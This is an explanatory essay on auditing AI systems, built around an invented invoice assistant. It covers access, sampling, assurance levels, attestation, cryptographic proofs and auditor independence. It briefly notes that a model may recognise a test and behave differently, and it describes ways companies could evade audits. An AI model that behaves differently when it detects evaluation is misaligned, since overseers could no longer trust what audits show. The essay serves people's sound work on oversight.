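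A model's internals can also provide evidence that it lacks a tendency. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Queries can show only that it didn't do so in the cases tested. If an auditor finds that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is better evidence that it can't tailor its answers to their politics. But the tools for reading internal activity are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and an auditor could miss a distinction that the model makes.

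*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least queries, because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work whatever its design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also says that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and the company may test a different configuration from the one it uses. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since Casper and colleagues want deeper access in addition to queries.

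For a bounded system, documents and settings are often more useful than the model's internals. To check the €5,000 ceiling, the auditor needs the payment software's code and its live settings, but not the parameters of the assistant's model. Full internals matter when the claim is about the model itself, for example that it lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses.

### Trade secrets and compromises

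Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or methods. A leak could give trade secrets to competitors, and anyone with a copy of the parameters could run the model without its safeguards. While lobbying the EU on its AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying performance than access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and propose ways to reduce it.

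One option is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let auditors run their analyses there remotely. They could write the analyses using a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some intermediate results would still let a clever auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

Auditors can also work in a clean room, where they can examine material but can't take it away. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes one as a remote desktop that can reach only approved services. The clipboard, external drives and screen capture don't work, and software records everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive material, the auditor would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Only technical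 specialists would get this access, while other auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems.

Developers can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI did both when it let Apollo Research read the normally hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. Such limits reduce what anyone could copy, but they also weaken the evidence. An auditor who makes 1,000 queries a day for five days and finds no failures still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700.

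In a clean room, recording the audit conflicts with keeping the tests secret. Gomez and colleagues want a record of everything the auditor does, while Brundage and colleagues don't want the company to see the tests, since it could prepare for them next time. Software that keeps each side's secrets from the other may resolve this. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

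Legal penalties would protect developers too. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and can face sanctions for breaking them. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. This is a good response to the worry about trade secrets but a weaker one to the worry about stolen parameters, since every additional person with access adds some risk.

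The invented company has less to hide. The auditor could read its settings on a company laptop, with the suppliers' personal details removed.

### Reading the design and the live settings

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between how well a control is designed and whether it works in operation. They write about internal audit, which a company's own auditors carry out for its board, but the distinction is just as useful to outside auditors. Their example is the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for handling security incidents but left known software flaws unrepaired. Attackers exploited those flaws in 2017.

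The invented assistant's clause 4 allows the software to pay a supplier only if nobody has changed the supplier's bank details in the past ten working days. The design document includes this rule, and the code correctly compares the date of the last change with a waiting period that it reads from a settings file. In the test copy of the software, that period is ten working days, and the test copy passed all of the company's own tests of the clause.

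The auditor then opens the settings file on the live system and finds a waiting period of zero. When the company launched the assistant, it loaded all 2,000 suppliers into a new register, and the software treated every entry as a change of bank details. The rule would have blocked every payment for two weeks. An engineer set the waiting period to zero to avoid this and forgot to restore it.

Clause 4 is therefore satisfied in the documentation but not in practice. Over the six months, 60 suppliers changed their bank details, and the assistant made 57 payments within ten working days of a change. The company phones these suppliers on numbers it had before the changes, and all of them confirm the new accounts. It has lost no money, but only because no fraudster tried to redirect a payment.

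The auditor could also have found this by changing a dummy supplier's details on the live system and requesting a payment. Reading the file took a few minutes and also showed the cause.

### Sampling the records

Under Clause 1, the assistant handles only supplier invoices. The auditor checks this against one month of the activity log, without telling the company in advance which month. The log for that month has 4,200 entries, each with an invoice number, an order number, an amount and an outcome. The auditor picks 300 at random, looks up the original documents and finds that all 300 entries record genuine invoice work.

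If 1% of the month's entries had recorded other work, a sample of 300 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all. But if someone had misused the assistant once, the sample would have had only a 7% chance of including that entry. The clause forbids any other use, so a clean sample is evidence of compliance but not proof.

The sample also can't reveal work that was never logged, so the auditor asks the model's supplier for its usage records. These show 4,212 runs in the same month, 12 more than the log. An engineer says the software repeats a run when the model takes too long to answer. The auditor doesn't have to rely on the engineer's word, because the error records show 12 such delays at matching times.

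Brundage and colleagues propose a similar comparison for AI developers, which they call compute accounting. An auditor would compare the computing power a company used with the work it reported, and a large gap could point to an undisclosed model. They say this is technically difficult, so less intensive audits would probably have to rely on the company's own figures.

### Rerunning old tests and writing new ones

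Under clause 9, the assistant must refer at least 95% of forged invoices to a clerk, counting only forgeries that satisfy clause 4. The company's engineers tested it on 200 forgeries and reported that it missed two. The auditor reruns 50 of these tests, including the two misses, and gets the same results. This suggests the company reported its test honestly. It doesn't show the test was hard, since the engineers who built the system also wrote the forgeries.

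The auditor then asks two retired fraud investigators to write 153 new forgeries. The plan agreed in advance allows at most three misses, the limit for a test of this size, and the assistant misses four.

The assistant caught 97.4% of the forgeries but did not pass, because the test leaves too much doubt about its true detection rate. The auditor reports that the company has not shown that the assistant meets clause 9, not that the assistant breaks it. The company can pay for a larger test with new forgeries and a pass mark fixed in advance.

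New tests are useful only until models are trained on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep an auditor's test material or train models on it. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests, so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned from them. They report that some developers have updated a model halfway through an outside evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy.

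### Interviewing staff

After reviewing documents and software records, the auditor can interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing people in several departments, because safety staff, engineers and managers may describe the same decision differently.

In the invented company, a clerk mentions that when the assistant refers an invoice to her, she pastes its explanation into an email to the supplier, which saves her a few minutes each time. But under clause 7 the assistant can't send text to anyone outside the company, and the safety case had listed this kind of pasting as something that would defeat the claim. The network settings are correct, so the auditor would not have found the problem by reading them.

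Gomez and colleagues suggest asking for a documented case in which a company's safety rules stopped or changed a decision. For the invented company, the auditor could ask when clause 10, which ends the approval after a change to the system, last delayed a new version. If it never has, the system may not have changed or staff may be ignoring the clause, and the auditor could check the version history to find out which.

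### Grading, reporting and checking repairs

An auditor grades each finding by how much harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. Gomez and colleagues give a made-up example of a finding graded medium, in which a company deletes records of conversations before its investigators can use them. The audit report explains the consequence, recommends keeping records of flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days, sets a deadline, and names the person responsible for the fix.

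The findings on the invoice assistant, also invented, could look like this:

| Clause | Evidence | Result | Grade | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | 300 of 4,200 records, compared with usage data | Met, as far as the sample can show | None | None |
| 4. Payment conditions | The live settings file | Not met: the waiting period is zero | High | Restore ten working days, and require two people to approve any change |
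| 7. Required inability | An interview with a clerk | Not met: a clerk sends the assistant's text to suppliers | Medium | Give clerks standard wording for emails |
| 9. Forged invoices | 153 new forgeries, four missed | Not shown | Medium | Run a larger test with new forgeries |

Clause 4 gets the highest grade even though the company lost no money. A fraudster who tricked an employee into changing a supplier's bank details could have received a payment the same day.

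The company sees a draft before the auditor finishes the report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, add evidence and respond to the conclusions, but not control them. Its objections would go on record, and an arbitrator would settle disputes the two sides can't resolve. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

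The final report gives the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, and the conclusions with the reasoning behind them. The board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

The auditor should retest each fix before closing a finding, rather than rely on the company's word. For clause 4, the auditor changes a dummy supplier's bank details on the live system and requests a small payment the next day, which the software must refuse. After eleven working days, the auditor tries again, and the payment must go through. The auditor also confirms that a single engineer can no longer change the waiting period, since otherwise the same mistake could recur at the next bulk update.

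The report's conclusions hold only for the configuration the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking the parts that change faster more often, perhaps reviewing management and safety culture once a year, models after every major release, and settings continuously. The company could run a nightly program that compares the live settings with the audited ones and alerts the auditor to any difference. If someone had set the waiting period to zero after the audit, the program would have detected the change within a day.

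### A prototype procedure for ordinary systems

An auditor with no established procedure has to invent many of these steps. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a procedure that outsiders could use on many kinds of system. They prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" because they associate audits with finding fault after deployment, while their procedure can start during development and also examines how the system was built.

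They set five requirements for it. It should cover both the development process and the results, include every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works. The prototype consists of four documents:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for each group of people
- a grid for rating the system against good practice
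- a template for the report

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the procedure is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They found that the procedure needs to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

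This is thin evidence, as Kim and colleagues largely acknowledge. The designers ran both trials themselves, so the trials give little evidence of whether another auditor could use the documents as well as they did. The outside experts judged only how useful the procedure seemed to them. Kim and colleagues also don't try to show that a better development process leads to a better system, and they call for larger and longer studies.

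The prototype's most useful feature for the invented company may be that it includes the people a system affects. A small supplier that photographs its invoices might tell the auditor that it is always paid late because the assistant refers most photographs to a clerk. None of the ten clauses covers late payment, so an auditor who checked only the specification would not ask about it.

### Four levels of assurance

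Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their descriptions.

| Level | What the auditor checks | For how long | What the auditor must assume | Who could rely on the result |
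|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, mainly through queries to several versions with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are true. | Someone who trusts the company and wants a check for obvious faults |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems with some access to internals, samples of training and test records, reruns of company tests, and interviews across departments | Several months or more | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. | Someone who thinks the company may be careless but not dishonest |
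| AAL-3, high | Any system, record or decision, with full internals and continuous monitoring | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. | Someone who suspects the company of cutting corners or hiding problems |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this plus the hardware, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuously | Nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. | Rival governments checking an agreement |

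An audit's assurance level affects what the auditor can conclude. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure. Neither auditor could rule out a hidden model. An AAL-3 auditor should notice a large undisclosed training run, but Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical reader shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

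They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues write that the best existing work had reached AAL-1, and that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at AAL-1. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, so this classification isn't fully independent. Anthropic's report assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage. METR examined the methods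 and evidence and read an unredacted version, so it could say whether the redactions were reasonable. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked largely from written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions, and didn't inspect the most sensitive evidence itself.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of highly capable general-purpose AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could provide the long-term presence that AAL-3 requires. Reaching that level will also depend on what the evaluators are allowed to examine.

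The scheme doesn't fit the invoice assistant well. It covers companies that develop models, and at $300,000 a year even the cheapest audit would add $6 to the cost of each of the 50,000 invoices. Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too. Auditing the model matters less for a bounded system, because the payment ceiling holds whatever the model outputs. The detection rate for forgeries depends on the model, but the auditor can measure that rate without knowing how the developer trained the model.

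It would make more sense to give each clause of the invented specification its own level. The auditor can have high confidence in the €5,000 ceiling after reading a short piece of code and the live settings, but less in clause 1 after checking one month's records. In both cases the auditor assumes the company has shown the software it really uses. At AAL-2 and above, auditors must check that the model they tested is the one in use.

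## Showing that the audited system is the one in use

The auditor's nightly comparison of settings works only because the invented company lets the auditor read its live system. The company's suppliers and bank don't have that access, so they can't tell whether a payment came from the audited invoice assistant or from a version that engineers altered last week. If the engineers change one thing a week, such as the model, its standing instructions, a tool or a permission, they will have made 26 changes six months after the audit.

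Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that customers who send a prompt to a hosted language model receive only text. They can't tell which model wrote it, whether the provider stored the parameters less precisely than advertised, or whether the provider cut the answer short. Providers have a reason to do these things, because smaller models and models with less precise parameters are cheaper to run.

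### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If the auditor prints the audited file's fingerprint in the report, anyone who later has a file can check whether it is the audited one by comparing fingerprints.

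The auditor of the invoice assistant should fingerprint six things separately: the model, the standing instructions, the list of functions, the payment software, its settings file and the network settings. A fingerprint of the model alone would miss most of the changes that matter to a bounded system. Hashing the six fingerprints together gives one fingerprint for the whole system. If that one changes, comparing each of the six with its audited value shows which part changed. (Cryptographers call a larger structure of this kind a Merkle tree.) The system fingerprint excludes the supplier register, which changes whenever a supplier moves office.

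Fingerprints don't show how much a change matters. Correcting a typing error in the instructions alters the fingerprint as thoroughly as replacing the instructions entirely. Fingerprints also identify files without showing which files the computer is running. A dishonest company could keep the audited files on a disk for the auditor and run something else.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of the computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The hardware can then attest to what is running inside:

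1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the basic software and of the program it loads.
2. The person checking sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints and the number with a secret key that its makers designed to be impossible to extract.
4. The person checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with those in the audit report.

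Attestation covers only what the hardware measured. An attestation of only the invented company's payment program would not have shown, at any point in the six months, that the settings file set the waiting period to zero. The measurement has to include the settings file, and the program has to reject new settings after it starts.

In 2024, Apple announced a large deployment of this technique in Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple promised to publish every production version and record each one in a log that nobody can alter without detection. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that the servers must give Apple's staff no special access, even during a serious outage, and must prevent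 anyone from widening access by loading more software while the servers run. Outside researchers can download each release, start it on a Mac and modify it to look for faults, as Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains.

Apple's guarantee covers who can read the user's data, but not the quality of the model's answers. If a listed release contains a flaw, the servers will still correctly attest that they are running it, so the guarantee depends on researchers finding the flaw.

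### Running the audit inside an enclave

An enclave can also settle the conflict over access between developers and auditors. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which each side encrypts its material so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave runs the tests on the model, releases a single overall result, and signs a statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log before answering.

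Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They compressed the model to fit into the enclave's memory and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
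| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, running the prototype in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave itself slowed the processor by only 10%. Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs, and from renting a larger machine to hold the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that enclaves on GPUs would reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 such an enclave could not span several GPUs, so it could not hold a model too large for one GPU.

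At 2,000 tokens per invoice, processing the invented company's 50,000 invoices a year would cost $5,800 in the prototype's enclave and $120 on a GPU. The company could afford the enclave, but each invoice would take 18 minutes there, so the company would need three machines running day and night.

The design has two weaknesses that matter for audits. First, a developer may audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement proving that the compressed model was made from it. The two models scored 51.4% and 58.9% on the same questions, so proof of origin doesn't show that they behave alike. Second, everyone has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for example by tampering with how a computer addresses its memory. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware makes a false result less likely, but it also gives a thief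 more places to steal the model.

### Proving that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's parameters that the provider can later use to prove facts about them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produces this output when given this prompt. A proof that reveals nothing else about the parameters is called a zero-knowledge proof.

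Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck to prove such sums without the checker having to redo them. Suppose the provider claims that 2²⁰ terms, about a million, add up to v. Each term can be labeled with 20 binary digits. Let g be a polynomial in 20 variables that equals the matching term when the variables are set to that term's digits.

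1. The provider sends a polynomial s(X), which should be the sum of g over all values of the other 19 variables, with the first one left open as X.
2. The checker tests whether s(0) + s(1) = v, then picks a random number r.
3. The provider now has to prove in the same way that g, with its first variable fixed at r, sums to s(r).
4. After 20 rounds every variable has a fixed value, and the checker has to verify only one value of g, using the commitment.

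If v is wrong, the provider must send a false polynomial in some round to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, so if the checker draws from q possible numbers, the provider goes undetected with a probability of at most 20d/q. Solberg's system draws from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so this probability is negligible. Practical systems replace the checker's random numbers with hashes of the messages so far, so the provider can write the whole proof alone.

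Sums like these need exact arithmetic, but ordinary models round their numbers, and the rounding can vary with how the software groups the calculations. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. An auditor relying on these proofs should test the converted model.

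### What the proofs cost

As recently as November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical. It cited a time of about 2,646 seconds per token for a general-purpose compiler applied to a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cited an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming a separate proof for every token. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, and proving has become much faster.

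| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass, not a whole written answer |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not fully hide the parameters |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | By default, proves one token |

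The figures come from different hardware and security settings, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, warn against comparing such figures directly. The FlashProve time is the one quoted in *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and Solberg reports that it processes about 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 prompts together. It hides the model's parameters, but it doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it doesn't just pick the most likely token.

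Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving all 50,000 of the invented company's invoices would cost $3,200 a year. But each proof reveals a little about the model's parameters, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A vendor that attached a proof to every invoice would reach that number after 100 working days. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models that are already public.

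Other methods reduce the provider's computation by checking less or by leaving more work to the customer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and has been run on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all its intermediate results and reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. A single check could miss a small deviation, so the method suits a customer who makes many requests and needs to catch a cheating provider only eventually. With *Maverick*, the server does no extra work, but the customer's computer has to check the answers and, for the 400 GB model that FlashProve also handles,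 store 3.3 GB of data.

A developer can use the same mathematics to prove a test score to an auditor. In the procedure described in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to the questions. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on adding up measurements of the separate operations rather than timing a complete run. Unlike in an enclave audit, the developer sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

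### Proving what a model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early method for showing that a developer trained a model on the data it says it used, such as a filtered collection. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the training code and the copies of the model saved during training. The auditor can rerun a few stretches of training, each starting from a saved copy, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy.

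Rerunning the whole training process would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues developed a less demanding test based on how models memorise text. They measured memorisation of a piece of text as the model's average error on text it has never seen, minus its error on that piece. In experiments on GPT-2 and other small models, memorisation jumped just after the model trained on a piece and then faded. If the developer claims that the model trained on certain documents between the fifth and sixth saved copies, the jump should appear in the sixth. They also had the developer fix the random starting point and the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent a false history that ends in the same model. The checks could add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in training.

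They describe the method as a set of heuristics without a proof of security, and accept that it will almost certainly miss a false claim about only a few documents. This is a serious gap for a claim about filtering, because the auditor wants to know whether a small amount of dangerous text stayed in. The memorisation test is better at finding documents that the developer claimed to have used but left out than at finding such text. The auditor also has to see the data and the model.

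Full cryptographic proofs of training would close these gaps, but they still require far too much computation for large models. According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA, a system for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of a light form of further training, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 such steps would take at least two weeks, and these steps change only a small set of added parameters, whereas training a model from scratch changes all of them. *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that AI chips could instead attest to the code, data and amount of computation behind a model. That would take less computation, but auditors would again have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

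### A faulty system, or a second one

All of these methods can show which system is in use, but they don't measure how safe or reliable it is. If the audited assistant pays one forged invoice in ten, a perfect proof shows only that the same assistant is in use. Liang and colleagues likewise warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

An attestation from one machine also doesn't rule out another machine running something else. The invented company could send attestations from an audited assistant that handles 50 invoices a day while an unaudited copy handles the other 150. The company could prevent this by having the payment software accept requests only from a machine that attests to the audited fingerprints. The auditor would then ask the bank for a list of every login that can pay from the company's account, since another login would bypass the payment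 software.

Governments would find this much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers agreements that require states to evaluate the risks of powerful models before deploying them widely. A state could attest to every model in its declared data centres and still run a different model in an undeclared data centre.

### Changes that trigger a new audit

Fingerprints show only that something changed, so people have to decide in advance which changes matter. Clause 10 of the invented specification lists the main ones, such as a new model or function. The audit contract should let the auditor decide whether any other change matters, because an engineer with a deadline has an incentive to call a change minor.

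If every change required a full audit, a system that changed weekly would need 52 audits a year. Fingerprinting each part of the system separately reduces this work. When an engineer rewords the standing instructions, the payment software's fingerprint stays the same, so the auditor's findings about the €5,000 ceiling still apply and only the test with forged invoices needs repeating. Designers can help by putting the limits in a small program that engineers rarely need to change.

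Some changes don't alter any fingerprint the company can see. For example, a vendor that hosts the model may update it without telling anyone. The company can detect this by sending the same 150 old invoices every night and comparing the answers. If an update changes the answer for 2% of invoices, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 150 answers will differ. The rounding that Solberg had to eliminate can also make answers vary a little when nothing has changed, so the company should first measure the normal variation. The activity log can also show signs of a change, such as a sudden fall in the share of invoices that the assistant refers to a clerk.

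An expiry date covers whatever these checks miss, including new methods of fraud that leave the system unchanged. *How to not build AGI* proposes a strict form of expiry for powerful AI, in which chips run a model only for a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a governing body renews the licence. The invented company could do this on a small scale by giving the assistant a payment login that expires after twelve months unless the auditor renews it. If the audit is late, a clerk has to handle the invoices, so suppliers still get paid and the company has a reason to book the next audit in time.

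### A new model, a new supplier and an email tool

Suppose the invented company makes three changes in the month after its audit.

| Change | Does it void the audit? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Yes, until the auditor has examined it | Repeat the forgery test for clause 9 and the connection tests for clause 7 |
| A new supplier | No | The usual ten-day wait before the first payment |
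| A tool that sends email | Yes, and repeating the tests can't restore it | Rewrite the specification and the safety case, then audit again |

The payment limits don't need a full review after a change of model. But the forgery detection rate was measured on the old model, and the network restrictions have been shown to hold only against that model. Both need new tests, even if the vendor calls the update an improvement.

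The specification covers new suppliers because it refers to whoever is on the register. That is enough when suppliers are added one at a time, but if the company bought a competitor and added 1,500 in a week, many invoices would have layouts that no test had included. The contract could require a new forgery test whenever the register has grown by 10%, or 200 suppliers, since the last audit.

The email tool violates clause 3, which lists the assistant's functions, and clause 7, which bans sending text to outsiders. It also meets the one condition for data theft that was previously missing. If the company only wants to tell suppliers that an invoice has arrived, a separate program could send every supplier the same fixed sentence on receipt. The audit would remain valid because the assistant would not be involved.

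## Keeping the auditor independent

The company that runs the invoice assistant chose the auditor, pays its fee, gave it access and will decide next year whether to hire it again. An auditor that rejects the assistant may lose that contract, and other companies may hear about the rejection and look for a more lenient auditor.

An auditor can favour a client without lying. In the invented audit, the assistant missed one forgery too many to pass. An auditor who wanted to keep the client could write that the assistant caught 97.4% of the forgeries, against a required 95%. Both figures would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the company had met clause 9. The auditor could also grade the missing waiting period as a minor finding because no money was lost.

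The conflict gets worse when the auditor sells the client other services. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Losing Enron as a client would have cost Andersen more than twice the audit fee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

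The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a reformed system and left the others under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither reward nor punish them.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
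- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

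The plants in the reformed system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

### How much of this applies to AI

The invented company's audit resembles the ones in Gujarat. The customer hires the auditor, many firms could do the work, and a second auditor could check most of the results by rereading the settings file or sending the assistant another batch of forgeries. A regulator or trade association could copy the Gujarat scheme almost unchanged for such systems. If the regulator or association rechecked one audit in ten at random, an auditor who falsified 20 reports in a year would have an 88% chance of having at least one rechecked.

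The scheme would be harder to apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Only a few organisations can assess those models, and they specialise in different things, so an auditor chosen at random would often be unsuitable. Rechecking an auditor's work also requires a right answer to compare it with. A second reading from a chimney can show that the first was false, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model would work against its developer.

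Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, so the plants had a reason to cut pollution once the reports became accurate. An accurate report about an AI system might change little if nobody had the power to act on it. The experiment also changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show that any one change would work alone. An AI company that lets a charity pay its evaluator but still chooses the evaluator has adopted only part of the reform.

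### Anthropic's first outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised their embedded evaluators almost as much access as employees have. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

Accenture was already Anthropic's commercial partner. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic funds the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

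In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also demanded independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Accenture doesn't meet the first of these conditions. Faculty may still do honest work, and its chief executive has said that independence is critical. But if Faculty's report is favourable, readers will find it hard to tell how much the partnership influenced it.

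Evaluators and companies also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on the 5th. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one.

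Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that it did not apply to all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

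The companies had exercised this kind of control before. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post.

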